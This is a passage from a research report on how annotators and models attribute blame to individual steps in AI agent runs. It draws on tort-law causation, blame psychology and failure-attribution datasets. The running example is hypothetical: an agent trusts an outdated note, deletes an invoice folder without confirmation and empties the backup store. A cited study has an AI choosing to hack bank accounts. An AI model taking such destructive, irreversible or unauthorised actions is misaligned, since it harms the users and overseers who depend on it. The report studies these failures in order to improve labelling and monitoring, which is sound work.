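| Comparative fault | The agent, less the company's share for the note | Divided | Divided, with most for the administrator |

The rules differ most in the case of the careless administrator. Two of them place the whole loss on the person who acted last, while under the others the agent's earlier mistake can count as well. In the original run, all the rules place the blame on the agent, but they hardly help to decide which of its steps was at fault. Courts can usually leave that question open, because the same defendant took every step and would pay the same damages whichever one a judge chose.

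### Is proximate cause a fact?

*Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928) shows how hard it can be to explain a court's choice. In 1924 a New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy. The boy's mother told him to return it, but the shopkeeper refused to take it back, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it, and while he and a friend were shooting at a target, a shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable, using the legal scholar Joseph Beale's test of whether the defendant's "active force" had "come to rest in a position of apparent safety". But Beale had discussed explosives that pass through an adult's hands before reaching a child, and had concluded that the original supplier was not the proximate cause of what the child did.

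*Formalists* such as Beale think that proximate cause is a fact about the world, which judges establish and then use to decide who is liable. *Realists* think that judges decide who ought to pay and then describe that person's act as the proximate cause. Andrews took a realist view in his *Palsgraf* dissent, where he wrote that the law's refusal to trace events beyond a certain point is "not logic" but "practical politics."

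Knobe and Shapiro argue for a position between the two, in which people first judge whether an act violated a norm. This judgement affects whether they regard the act as *the* cause, which in turn affects whether they hold the person liable. The reasoning isn't circular, because judging that an act was wrong is different from judging that somebody is liable for its consequences. They base this view on experiments in which people more readily called an action a cause if it broke a rule.

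They therefore predict that when a harm required two acts, the later act supersedes the earlier one if it is more abnormal, meaning more unusual, more wrong or both. If a driver negligently injures someone, a doctor's ordinary negligence in treating the injury does not supersede the driver's, because it is no worse. A nurse's revenge attack on the patient would supersede it. The careless and spiteful administrators fit the same pattern.

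Realists have trouble explaining why judges separate causation from liability. Knobe and Shapiro point out that many American states do not let close relatives sue each other for negligence. A husband who drives drunk and runs over his wife may owe her nothing, but no judge would deny that he caused her injuries. Formalists have trouble explaining why the wrongness of an act often affects whether courts treat it as a cause. The philosopher Michael Moore, a formalist, replies that such decisions are mistakes, because wrongness cannot give an act more physical effect. Knobe and Shapiro answer that finding a proximate cause means *selecting* one of the many contributing causes, and an act's wrongness can be a reason to select it without increasing its effect.

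Their theory wrongly implies that a burglar's act supersedes a hotel's negligence in leaving a safe unlocked, because burglary is worse. They propose an exception for people whose duty is to protect others from wrongdoing, but acknowledge that no experiments yet support it. Sebok objects that the theory also fails for the gun dropped on a toe. Dropping something heavy is normal for a child, so the adult would wrongly remain liable under the theory, whereas the risk rule gives the right answer.

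Others doubt that ordinary judgements are the right evidence. According to *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence*, the meaning of a legal concept depends on how legal officials use it, not on how the public does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) notes that many researchers see their experiments as supplementing legal argument rather than replacing it. *Proximate Cause Decoded* questions whether the doctrine is as incoherent as its critics suppose. It separates cases with several causes from cases with several risks, and argues that this distinction makes the courts' decisions reliably predictable.

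Annotators are usually not lawyers, so Knobe and Shapiro's claim about ordinary people matters more for labelling than their claim about judges. If it is right, an annotator asked which step *caused* the harm will partly report which step broke a rule. In the invoice run, the annotator would then be more likely to choose step 5 than the false belief at step 2, even though the loss depended on both.

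### What carries over to labels

Law allocates losses among people and can hold several of them liable for the same loss. A label on one agent's steps is meant to change what that agent does next time. The legal rules about later actors are therefore a poor guide for training. An administrator's spiteful act may relieve the agent of liability for the permanent loss, but deleting a folder without confirmation is a bad habit whatever the administrator does afterwards.

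Tort law also requires actual harm. As Knobe and Shapiro note, somebody who shoots at you and misses may be guilty of a crime, but you cannot sue them for intentional battery. This requirement makes sense for compensating victims but less so for labelling behaviour, because an agent that skips the confirmation and happens to delete an empty folder has made the same mistake at step 5. Annotators who look for unsafe steps only in runs that ended badly will miss that mistake.

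The risk rule transfers better. For each careless or rule-breaking step, annotators can ask whether the harm was the kind that made the step wrong. This requires knowing what the rule was for. In the example of the forbidden compression tool, the harm was not of that kind. Annotators can still label step 4 for slowing down other people's work, but they should not blame it for the invoices, because a system trained on that label might learn that compressing files endangers data.

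The answer also depends on how broadly the annotator describes the harm. In one case, lightning struck an oil tank that the defendant had failed to clean, and the tank exploded. The court held the defendant liable because an explosion in a dirty oil tank was foreseeable, even though the lightning was not. The same harm looks like a freak accident if it is described as "an explosion caused by lightning". Two annotators could disagree about step 5 in the same way if the folder held something unexpected, such as the employee's family photographs. One might call the harm "loss of files somebody needed", which the confirmation rule was meant to prevent. The other might call it "loss of private photographs", which the rule was not meant to prevent. The instructions would have to specify how general the description should be.

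## How people distribute blame over a chain of events

Knobe and Shapiro's theory of proximate cause depends on how ordinary people pick one cause out of several. Psychologists have studied this since at least the early 1980s, usually by presenting a few events that lead to a bad result and asking people to rate each event or choose one. The participants read short stories or watched simple games, mostly about people, and none of them read the log of an agent's run. We can therefore only predict from these experiments how an annotator would assign blame in the missing-invoices run.

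### The first event or the last

When each event causes the next, people tend to blame the first one. In a 1987 experiment by Wells, Taylor and Turtle, a man arrived late after a series of mishaps, each causing the next. Participants rated the earliest mishap as a greater cause of his lateness than any later one, according to *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions* by Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues. *Relative importance of prior and immediate events*, by Vinokur and Ajzen, reports the same preference in two experiments. In the first, 170 students judged how much the members of a team had contributed to its success or failure, and gave more weight to those who started solving the problem than to those who finished. In the second, 206 students rated the causes of four life events. Their preference for earlier causes depended on causal order rather than order in time, and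 appeared only when all the causes were about equally relevant to the outcome.

When the events are independent, people tend to blame the last one. Miller and Gunasegaram devised the best-known example in 1990, and Segura and McCloy (2003) reprint it in *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations*. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins £1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses a head, then Cooper tosses a tail, so neither wins. In the original study, 92% of participants thought the first player was more likely to blame the second than the other way round. Yet neither player controlled how their coin landed, and they would also have won if Jones had tossed a tail.

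This preference seems weaker in everyday situations. Segura and McCloy told 132 students about Maria, who did some household tasks, left the house and had a car accident. They asked which task she could have skipped to avoid the accident. When Maria did nine tasks, 26% of students named the last one and no more than 10% named any other. When she did three or six, the last was still the most common answer, but its lead over most of the others was too small to be reliable.

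An annotator of the invoice run could see either kind of sequence, depending on the record. If the record includes the agent's reasoning, the annotator can see that the agent took delete rights and deleted the folder because it trusted the outdated note. These steps form a causal chain, so the annotator should tend to blame step 2. If the record contains only commands, the same steps may look like separate actions, and the annotator should tend to blame step 6, where the agent emptied the backup store.

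The prediction is tentative, because people sometimes blame later events in causal chains too. *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) varied the position of events in a chain and found that participants gave later events higher ratings overall.

### Spellman's model

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, tried to explain both preferences with one rule, which is that people treat an event as more of a cause the more it changes their estimate of how likely the outcome is. In the coin game, the chance of winning is 50% at the start and still 50% after the first toss. The second toss reduces it to zero, so people blame the second player.

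The same rule can favour the first event. In one of Spellman's experiments, Allen and Barry play a game as a team, and Allen goes first. If Allen does well, Barry gets an easy task, and if Allen does badly, Barry gets a hard one. The team wins if Barry succeeds. The table compares two cases. In the first, Barry succeeds 90% of the time at the easy task and 10% of the time at the hard one. In the second, he succeeds half the time at either. Both cases assume that Allen is as likely to do well as badly, and that both players fail.

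| | Barry finds one task much easier | Barry is equally good at both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After Allen does badly | 10% | 50% |
| After Barry fails | 0% | 0% |
| Change due to Allen | 40 points | 0 points |
| Change due to Barry | 10 points | 50 points |

Spellman's measure is the drop in prefix value from the replay experiments, calculated from the observer's own estimates instead of measured success rates. With the invented values used earlier for the invoice run, it predicts the most blame for step 2 and equal blame for steps 5 and 6. But an annotator who doesn't realise the note was outdated would see no drop at step 2, and might not lower their estimate of the chance of a good ending much until the agent deletes the folder.

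Spellman also found that blame depends on both the order in which events happen and the order in which people *learn* about them. An annotator who reads an incident report before opening the log could therefore distribute the blame differently from one who reads the log from the top. The order of a summary may also matter, because in the first three experiments of *The blame game*, participants blamed people more for actions that the text mentioned first, regardless of when the actions took place. If a summary of the invoice run described the deletion before the outdated note, this effect would increase the blame on step 5.

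### Where the probability rule fails

Spellman's rule failed in some later experiments. People prefer a voluntary human action to a physical event as the cause, even when both change the probability of the outcome by the same amount. Gerstenberg and colleagues also describe a 2003 study by David Mandel, whose participants considered a case in which someone is poisoned and then dies in a car crash. They named the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made death certain. Mandel suggested that people look for a sufficient event when asked for the cause of an outcome, but for a necessary one when asked how somebody could have prevented it.

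Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested how people assign responsibility when the outcome is settled before the last person acts. They invented a sport in which three athletes perform in turn, each scores between 0 and 10, and the team qualifies with at least 15 points. If the first two score 4 points or fewer between them, the team cannot qualify, whatever the third scores. For each of 32 teams, 41 participants estimated the chance of qualifying after each score, then rated how responsible each athlete was for the result.

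On some teams, all three athletes had identical scores, which separated the effect of order from the effect of doing worse than one's teammates. When the team could still qualify before the last performance, participants blamed the third athlete about as much as the other two. When it had already failed, they blamed the third about two points less on a ten-point scale. Spellman's rule predicts this reduction. But even after the team had certainly lost, participants blamed a third athlete who scored badly more than one who scored well, which the rule does not predict.

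Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest this happens because people also consider whether the contribution would have mattered in similar situations. A good performance would have let a slightly better team win. A bad one might mean that the athlete had stopped trying because the result was settled, or could not have done better anyway.

In a repeat of the experiment, 56 new participants learned that the athletes did not know each other's scores, and the reduction in blame disappeared. Participants excused the last athlete only when that athlete knew the result was already settled, because that knowledge gave the athlete a reason not to try.

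Suppose the company's backup had silently failed a week before the run. Emptying the backup store at step 6 would then change nothing, because the invoices would already be gone after step 5. These results predict that an annotator will still blame the agent for step 6, because the agent did not know that the backup was useless. If the agent had opened the store and found only corrupted files, the annotator should blame the agent less for emptying it.

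### Which alternative comes to mind

In a newer explanation, proposed by Henne and others in 2021, people judging whether an event caused an outcome imagine situations in which some events went differently, and they change recent events more often than earlier ones. This habit would explain both the preference for later events and the preference for earlier ones. Five experiments with a total of 5,507 people supported the idea.

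A small calculation shows how one habit can have opposite effects. Suppose someone imagines the earlier of two events not happening in 10% of the situations they consider and, independently, the later one not happening in 50%. Each event's strength as a cause is the probability of the outcome when the event happens minus the probability when it doesn't.

- If the outcome needs both events, the later event has a strength of 0.9, because the outcome follows it whenever the earlier event is also present and never occurs without it. The earlier event has a strength of 0.5.
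- If either event is enough, the outcome still occurs in 90% of the situations without the later event, so the later event has a strength of only 0.1. The earlier event again has a strength of 0.5.

So we would expect people to pick the later event as the cause when both were needed, and the earlier one when either was enough. Henne and colleagues found this reversal. They also found that the pattern weakened when they asked some participants to imagine the earlier event turning out differently, and strengthened when they asked others to imagine this for the later event. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed what people imagined and the causal judgements changed too.

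Quillien, O'Neill and Henne applied the idea to a harder case in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*. Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would stop it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package gets through. In data that other researchers had collected, people were more inclined to call Clara a cause when she acted last. Quillien and colleagues fitted these judgements with a model in which each event has a "stability", the probability that people leave it unchanged when they imagine an alternative. The best-fitting stabilities were 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third.

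The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average judgements. A rival model, in which people favour recent events without imagining anything, reached 0.81. When Quillien and colleagues tested the models on data left out of the fitting, theirs predicted better by about one and a half standard errors, which is modest support. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested several models on a realistic case with both near and distant causes, and none explained everything.

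In the invoice run, the invoices were permanently lost only because the agent both deleted the folder and emptied the backup store. Of the two, an annotator should therefore choose the later step, step 6. In the variant with a script scheduled for midnight, the agent's actions and the script were each enough to lose the invoices, so the annotator should blame the agent, which acted first. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same answer for this variant.

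### Intentions and broken rules

The order of events often affects blame less than what somebody did and why. Lagnado and Channon found that people rated deliberate acts as more causal and more blameworthy than accidents or physical events. In a second experiment, people also gave higher ratings on both measures to actions with highly foreseeable consequences. In the invoice run, this suggests that people would blame the deliberate deletions at steps 5 and 6 more than the mistaken belief at step 2. The case for blaming step 6 would be even stronger if the agent had just seen a list of current invoices in the backup store.

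The influence of rules is even clearer in *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014), a study of 2,022 people recruited online. In the study's story, Alice and Zoe work for the same company. Nobody knows that the company's central computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. Participants read one version of the story and said whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither had caused the email, or that they weren't sure.

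| Version of the story | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both log in at once, no rule | Both, 81.5% | Neither, 11.1% |
| One logs in after the other, no rule | The later person, 43.9% | Both, 39.5% |
| Both log in at once, Zoe breaks a rule | Zoe alone, 80.4% | Both, 12.0% |
| Zoe logs in first and breaks a rule | Zoe alone, 62.7% | Both, 20.6%; Alice, 14.7% |

Breaking a rule therefore largely cancelled the advantage of acting earlier. The rule allowed Zoe to log in only in the afternoon, so that somebody would always be free to answer the phone, and was unrelated to emails.

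Under the legal risk rule, the forbidden compression tool at step 4 is not to blame for the lost invoices. Reuter and colleagues' results predict that many annotators will blame it anyway. The results also support the prediction from Knobe and Shapiro's theory that annotators will tend to blame step 5 rather than step 2.

When nobody had broken a rule, a bad outcome made people less willing to name a cause. The share who answered "neither" rose from 11.1% to 43.2% when the two logins deleted important customer emails instead of sending an empty email. An annotator might likewise refuse to choose a step in a run where harm results from actions that all look reasonable.

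Standards other than rules also matter. In a second experiment, Segura and McCloy gave 117 students another version of Maria's morning, in which eight of the nine tasks were housework and one was reading a magazine. Reading a magazine breaks no rule, but 30% of the students undid it first, and no more than 9% chose any other task. They chose it most often when it came last (40%) and least often when it came in the middle (19%). People could similarly blame an agent's only odd-looking step, especially if it comes near the end of the run.

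### Is this a bias?

Alicke (1992) argued in *Culpable Causation* that people exaggerate the causal role of whatever they want to condemn. In his first study, 174 students read about John, who was speeding home when he hit another car. Spilled oil, a hidden stop sign or the other driver's carelessness also contributed to the crash. Of the 87 students who read that John was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, 43 named him as the primary cause, compared with 69 of the 87 who read that he was hurrying to hide cocaine, even though his reason for speeding made no difference to the physics of the crash.

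Alicke's second study comes closer to having people choose a step. In it, 290 students read about Robert, who missed a concert because of four equally long delays. Only one delay was Robert's fault, and Alicke rotated the order. When asked how Robert could have arrived in time, students mentioned a police stop 57 times when he had been speeding, and at most 34 times in each version where the police had stopped him by mistake.

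These effects have limits. In another study, 382 students rated how far a poisoning had caused a man's death, compared with other factors. The rating was 0.8 points higher when the poisoner acted on purpose, but 5.9 points higher when the victim would not have died without the poison. Blameworthiness therefore affected the ratings, but much less than whether the death depended on the poison.

Alicke (2000) later developed this into a general theory, in which people react spontaneously to a harmful event and then review the evidence in a way that favours blaming whoever provokes the most negative feeling. Others think that sensitivity to norms is part of using the concept of a cause competently. In one of their standard examples, from *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008), a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who then has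 none left when she needs one. Only assistants are allowed to take pens, and people say that the professor caused the problem. This answer is sensible if the point of naming a cause is to identify what should have gone differently.

Reuter and colleagues' results do not fit either theory well. If only broken rules affect causal judgements, a bad outcome should not have changed the answers when nobody had broken a rule. If people exaggerate causes to justify blame, a bad outcome should have made them name more causes, but they named fewer. Reuter and colleagues suggest instead that people link causing something to being morally responsible for it, and are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for bad luck, but they did not test this directly. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2010) provides some evidence for the traditional view that causal judgements come before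 blame. In a case of negligence, ratings of causal impact predicted blame, while ratings of foreseeability and control did not.

The dispute affects how to improve labelling. If this is a bias, training annotators to ignore their feelings about a step might help. If annotators are using "cause" correctly, they should be asked a different question, such as whether the invoices would have survived without that step.

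### Harm through somebody else

An agent often acts on somebody's instructions, so annotators also have to divide blame between the person who gives an order and the one who carries it out. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, gave 90 people a story based on a real court case, in which Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica and she dies. Participants assigned Ben 58% of the causal responsibility and 54% of the blame, and Adam the rest. When participants could rate the two men separately, both men scored at least 75 out of 100 on causal responsibility, so participants did not treat Ben's deliberate act as breaking the causal link between Adam's instruction and Veronica's death.

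The result changes when an AI system carries out the order. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a scenario in which an AI system obtains money by hacking bank accounts. Versions of the scenario differed in who chose the goal and who chose the method, and just over 50 participants read each version. The scores below are out of 100.

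| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants put more blame on whoever chose the harmful method, even when that was the user, who acted earlier. In the first version, they thought the loss depended about equally on the user and the AI, but rated the user as more of a cause. A but-for test would not produce that difference. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instructions and the human doing the hacking. Participants then rated the human as more of a cause, whether or not the AI had specified the hacking.

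This experiment is the closest of these to an agent run, although it compares a person with a system rather than one step with another. Its results predict that an annotator will blame the agent for step 5 if the user only asked it to free disk space, but will put more of the blame on the user if the request was to delete "archive" without asking anyone. In further experiments, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the chain, which lowered participants' causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. When they split the system into a language model and an agentic tool, participants rated the tool as more causal.

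Harm can also spread without instructions, when people copy one another. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,777 people, in which participants traced blame back to whoever started the chain, as far as the second degree of separation. They blamed the initiator more when the behaviour branched out and did more damage. Suppose one agent writes "archive is unused" in a shared file, a second agent repeats the claim in its plan, and a third deletes the folder. If people judge agents the same way, annotators will trace some of the blame back to the first agent's note.

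### Knowing how it ended

All these judgements come from people who already know that something went wrong. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told only some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it to have been more likely all along than the others did. This effect, called *hindsight bias*, persisted even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

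*Outcome bias* affects how people rate a decision rather than how likely they think its result was. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, giving them all the information the decision maker had. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their own ratings too. Later studies have reproduced both effects.

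Hindsight should make the early warning signs in the invoice run look plainer to an annotator. The outdated note at step 2 might have seemed a minor uncertainty to anyone reading along, but it looks like an obvious danger once the invoices are gone. The annotator may then place the signal, the first step at which an observer could have seen the risk, at step 2 instead of step 3.

Hindsight can also change how much blame an early step gets. In the earlier example, the chance of a good ending fell from 0.90 to 0.50 at step 2. If knowing the ending makes an annotator believe that the chance fell to 0.20, Spellman's rule assigns a drop of 0.70 to step 2 and leaves only 0.20 for all the later steps. Hindsight could also reduce the blame, because an annotator who comes to believe that the loss was likely from the start has a smaller total drop to divide among the steps.

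According to Roese (2004), a satisfying explanation makes an outcome seem more inevitable, and vividly imagining other ways events could have gone reduces hindsight bias. An annotator who writes a neat account of how the note led to the loss may therefore make the bias worse. It might help to first write down how the run could have ended well after step 2, for example if the agent had asked for confirmation and somebody had recognised the folder.

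Outcome bias would lead annotators to label the same action differently depending on its result. When an agent deletes a folder without confirmation, an annotator will probably judge the deletion less harshly if the folder turns out to be empty than if it contained the company's invoices. A monitor trained on these labels would get conflicting examples of whether to stop such a deletion.

How much the ending matters may depend on what the annotator is judging. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an action was *wrong* mainly by what the person believed and wanted. When they judge blame and punishment, they also consider whether the person caused harm. The contents of the folder should therefore affect an annotator less when the question is whether step 5 was wrong than when it is how much blame step 5 deserves.

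Cushman also found that people judge a failed attempt to cause harm more leniently if the same harm then happens for an unrelated reason than if no harm happens. Suppose the agent deliberately tries to destroy the invoices, its command fails, and a disk fault destroys them an hour later. Annotators might blame the agent less for the failed command than if the invoices had survived, although its action was the same.

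## How reliably annotators name the step, and how the question is put to them

The experiments on blame only let us predict how annotators would label an agent's run. Several research teams have measured how well annotators agree, usually while building a data set. Two annotators who agree that a run was unsafe may still blame different steps, so agreement on the verdict and agreement on the step need to be measured separately.

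### Agreement on whether a run was unsafe

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do office and computer chores with simulated tools. To check the language model that graded the runs, two people independently read 216 complete runs and labelled each "safe", "unsafe" or "execution failed". They agreed on 210 runs, or 97%. The grading model gave the same label as both people on 202 of those 210.

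The two annotators worked from written criteria for each case. In one case, a user asks the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" using the office credentials. According to the criteria, the agent must notice before booking that nobody has said who the product leads are and that the office has several accounts. A run counted as safe only if every step met its criteria, but the annotators did not have to say which step failed, so they could agree on "unsafe" while blaming different steps.

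A raw percentage can exaggerate agreement when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each label 90% of runs unsafe at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The two random annotators get a kappa of 0. In the sample from *LPS-BENCH*, about a third of the runs were probably safe, judging by how the same three agents did on the whole benchmark. Chance agreement would then be about 56% and kappa about 0.94, which is still very high.

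*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 700 risky moments from real phone use. In one of them, the user wants to download a song, but the screen shows a page selling a subscription. An agent that asks the user what to do acts safely, one that taps "subscribe" acts unsafely, and one that goes to an unrelated page does nothing useful. Two people familiar with mobile apps independently judged 158 representative actions and agreed on 86.1% of them. The three labels were used fairly evenly, so chance agreement was about 37% and kappa was 0.78. On 40 borderline actions, they agreed 85.0% of the time and kappa was 0.75.

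Somebody had already chosen the risky moment for these annotators, so they did not have to find it. In an earlier stage, reviewers went through 477 proposed moments, marked 384 as correct and 59 as wrong, and skipped 34. They could see the proposed label while reviewing, which probably made them more likely to accept it.

### Agreement on the step

For Who&When, the data set of failed runs with one decisive step each, three experts on AI agents spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. If an agent had searched the web, the expert had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

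Zhang and colleagues divided the runs equally among the three experts. For each run, the expert named one responsible agent, one step and a reason, and noted any doubt. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They voted on each other's uncertain labels and still disagreed on some. All three then discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, and afterwards each expert reviewed some of another's work. Because only one expert labelled each run at first, there is no kappa for the data set as a whole.

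The guideline tells the expert to choose an agent first and then a step by that agent. If several agents made mistakes, the expert chooses the one whose mistake was most serious, and if none made an obvious mistake, the expert must still choose an agent. These rules can change which step is labelled. Suppose two agents share the invoice job. The first reads the outdated note and reports that the folder is unused, and the second deletes the folder. An expert who considers the deletion more serious has to pick a step by the second agent. The expert then can't label step 2, where the first agent trusted the note, although Zhang and colleagues' formal definition would select that step as the earliest decisive mistake.

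The best evidence that people can agree on a step comes from *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026). Two annotators with three years' experience in software development independently labelled the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs, which averaged about 50 steps. Their kappa was 0.78 before any discussion. Kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so they chose the same step in at least 78% of the runs. They had helped write the guideline, which counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction. An invoice agent that only considered whether the folder might be unused would not yet have made the error.

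This kappa is as high as the one for judging phone actions, but Wang, Xie and Huo chose runs likely to have a single answer. They began with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks or unfair tests, which left 364. Of these, they kept only the 102 that failed exactly one test, because a run that fails several tests may contain several unrelated mistakes. Someone who has to label everything an agent does cannot discard the difficult cases, and would probably see less agreement.

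Wang, Xie and Huo also tested the labels by replay. For 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators rewrote the labelled step without looking at the reference solution, and the agent continued from there, succeeding in all 30. This is good evidence that the labelled steps helped cause the failures, but not that they were the only steps that did, or the earliest. Correcting any one of steps 2, 5 and 6 would have saved the invoices, so a label on any of them would have passed the test. The test also lacked Canale and Soulis's control, in which the agent repeats its original action, so a few of the runs might have succeeded without the correction.

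### Comparing the origin with the decisive step

Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the model annotator Claude looked for the origin of each failure. In 88 Who&When runs, its answers compared with the experts' decisive steps as follows:

| Claude's origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At the experts' decisive step | 40 | 45% |
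| Earlier | 37 | 42% |
| Later | 11 | 13% |

When the origin was earlier, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the experts' step. The median difference was three steps. Both labels can be right in such runs, including the invoice run, where the note is at step 2 and the deletion is at step 5.

The 11 later origins are more troubling because, in most of them, the experts had labelled a real error that the agents later repaired, while a different error caused the failure. No person labelled the origins independently, though, so some of these disagreements may be Claude's mistakes.

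A text search of the raw runs, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 25 of the 58 longer Who&When runs. The program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed the coordinating agent in 4 of these runs and another agent in 21. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, so the labels are not necessarily wrong. But the experts had to name an agent, and could not answer that something outside the agents had ended the run.

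### When the agent gives up

Some failures have no step that made them unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. An agent succeeds if the database is in the right state at the end. For each step of a failed run, they tested whether the correct actions could still bring the database to that state afterwards. Their decisive step is the first one after which even the best possible controller could not succeed.

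Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the other 530, the task was still possible when the agent stopped, often by passing the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif call these failures *omissions*. The share of failures with a verifiable step differed widely between settings:

| Type of task | Agent's model | Failures | With a verifiable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
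| Airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| Coding | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| Shop, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| Telephone company | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

Even these shares depend on how "unavoidable" is defined. For the coding runs, the share was 7.6% when a failure counted as unavoidable if applying the reference repair no longer made the tests pass. It rose to 52.4% when a failure counted as unavoidable if the repair could no longer be applied to the agent's code.

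Naagarajan and Streif still needed a label for each omission, so they put it where the agent gave up, meaning the step where it handed over to a human or, if it never did, its last step using a tool. This convention explains why always choosing the last step, without reading anything, was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures on three of their sets of airline and shop runs. Many runs were also very short. In one set, 14 of the 34 failures had only one step, so the rule could not be wrong on those.

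In the longer Who&When runs, which people labelled, picking the last step is right only 12% of the time, so the result does not show that annotators generally prefer the last step. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures with a verified step, the average label moved from near the end of the run to just before the middle. The best of their three simple rules (pick the first, middle or last step) then scored 44%, against 43% for random guessing, although only 38 failures remained.

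The position of the step can still make a model annotator look better than it is. In the shorter Who&When runs, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, slightly more often than the best method Zhang and colleagues tested. In the published results that Naagarajan and Streif collected, the best later systems match the experts' step in 52% of the shorter runs and 29% of the longer ones, so they must be using what the runs contain. But these figures are far below the 96% match between the grading model and the two people in *LPS-BENCH*, where they judged only whether the run was safe.

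For an omission, the question "which step made the failure unavoidable?" has no correct answer. An annotator who must give one could choose the step where the agent gave up, the step where it should have acted, or the step where it formed the belief that made it stop. Naagarajan and Streif tested how much it helps to specify which step is meant. They asked an open-weight model, Mistral-Small-24B, for the decisive step, and it mostly chose early steps. They then asked again, explaining that the decisive step of an omission is where the agent gives up. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the other, and no right answer became wrong. Much of the model's apparent inability to read the runs therefore came from understanding the question differently.

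All these runs failed at a task, and few caused anything like serious damage. Destructive harm should more often be traceable to a verifiable step, since emptying the only backup store, for example, makes recovery impossible. But the run in which the security certificate expired would pose the same problem as the customer-service omissions.

### Labels from planted mistakes

Researchers can avoid arguments about timing by planting a mistake at a step they choose. They then know which step to label, but a planted mistake may be recognisable in ways a natural one is not. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a newer data set in which an added instruction makes the agent go wrong at one step. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. A reader should need to compare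 the two steps to notice the mistake.

Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that saw the reasoning at only one step at a time, so it could not compare steps. It found the planted mistake in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 59% of the mistakes in the first group. In all but one of those 311 runs, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the mistake. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points.

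Another data set, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures. A word-counting classifier that saw one turn at a time found the right turn in 66% of the planted failures but 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found it in 48% of the planted failures and 55% of the natural ones. Part of the difference arises because the planted failures came mostly from different kinds of task. Even so, a high score on planted mistakes is weak evidence that a model, or a monitor trained on the labels, would find the right turn in a natural run.

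### Better ways to ask

The easiest improvement is to define the moment in the instructions. The experiment with Mistral-Small-24B supports this, and Wang, Xie and Huo's annotators agreed well with each other using a definition they had worked out in advance. Neither study compared people who had a definition with people who did not.

**Intervals.** An annotator may know what went wrong without knowing exactly when it started. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had an annotator watch recordings of a simulated robot arm and mark two frames for each failure, the earliest at which it may have begun and one by which it had certainly happened. The annotator was told to aim for an interval of half a second to two seconds, and to widen it when in doubt. The annotator could also flag failures without a single moment, such as when a robot keeps circling, or answer "uncertain" if the images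 did not show enough. Each record took about 26 seconds. One person did all the labelling, so the study could not test whether intervals improve agreement between annotators.

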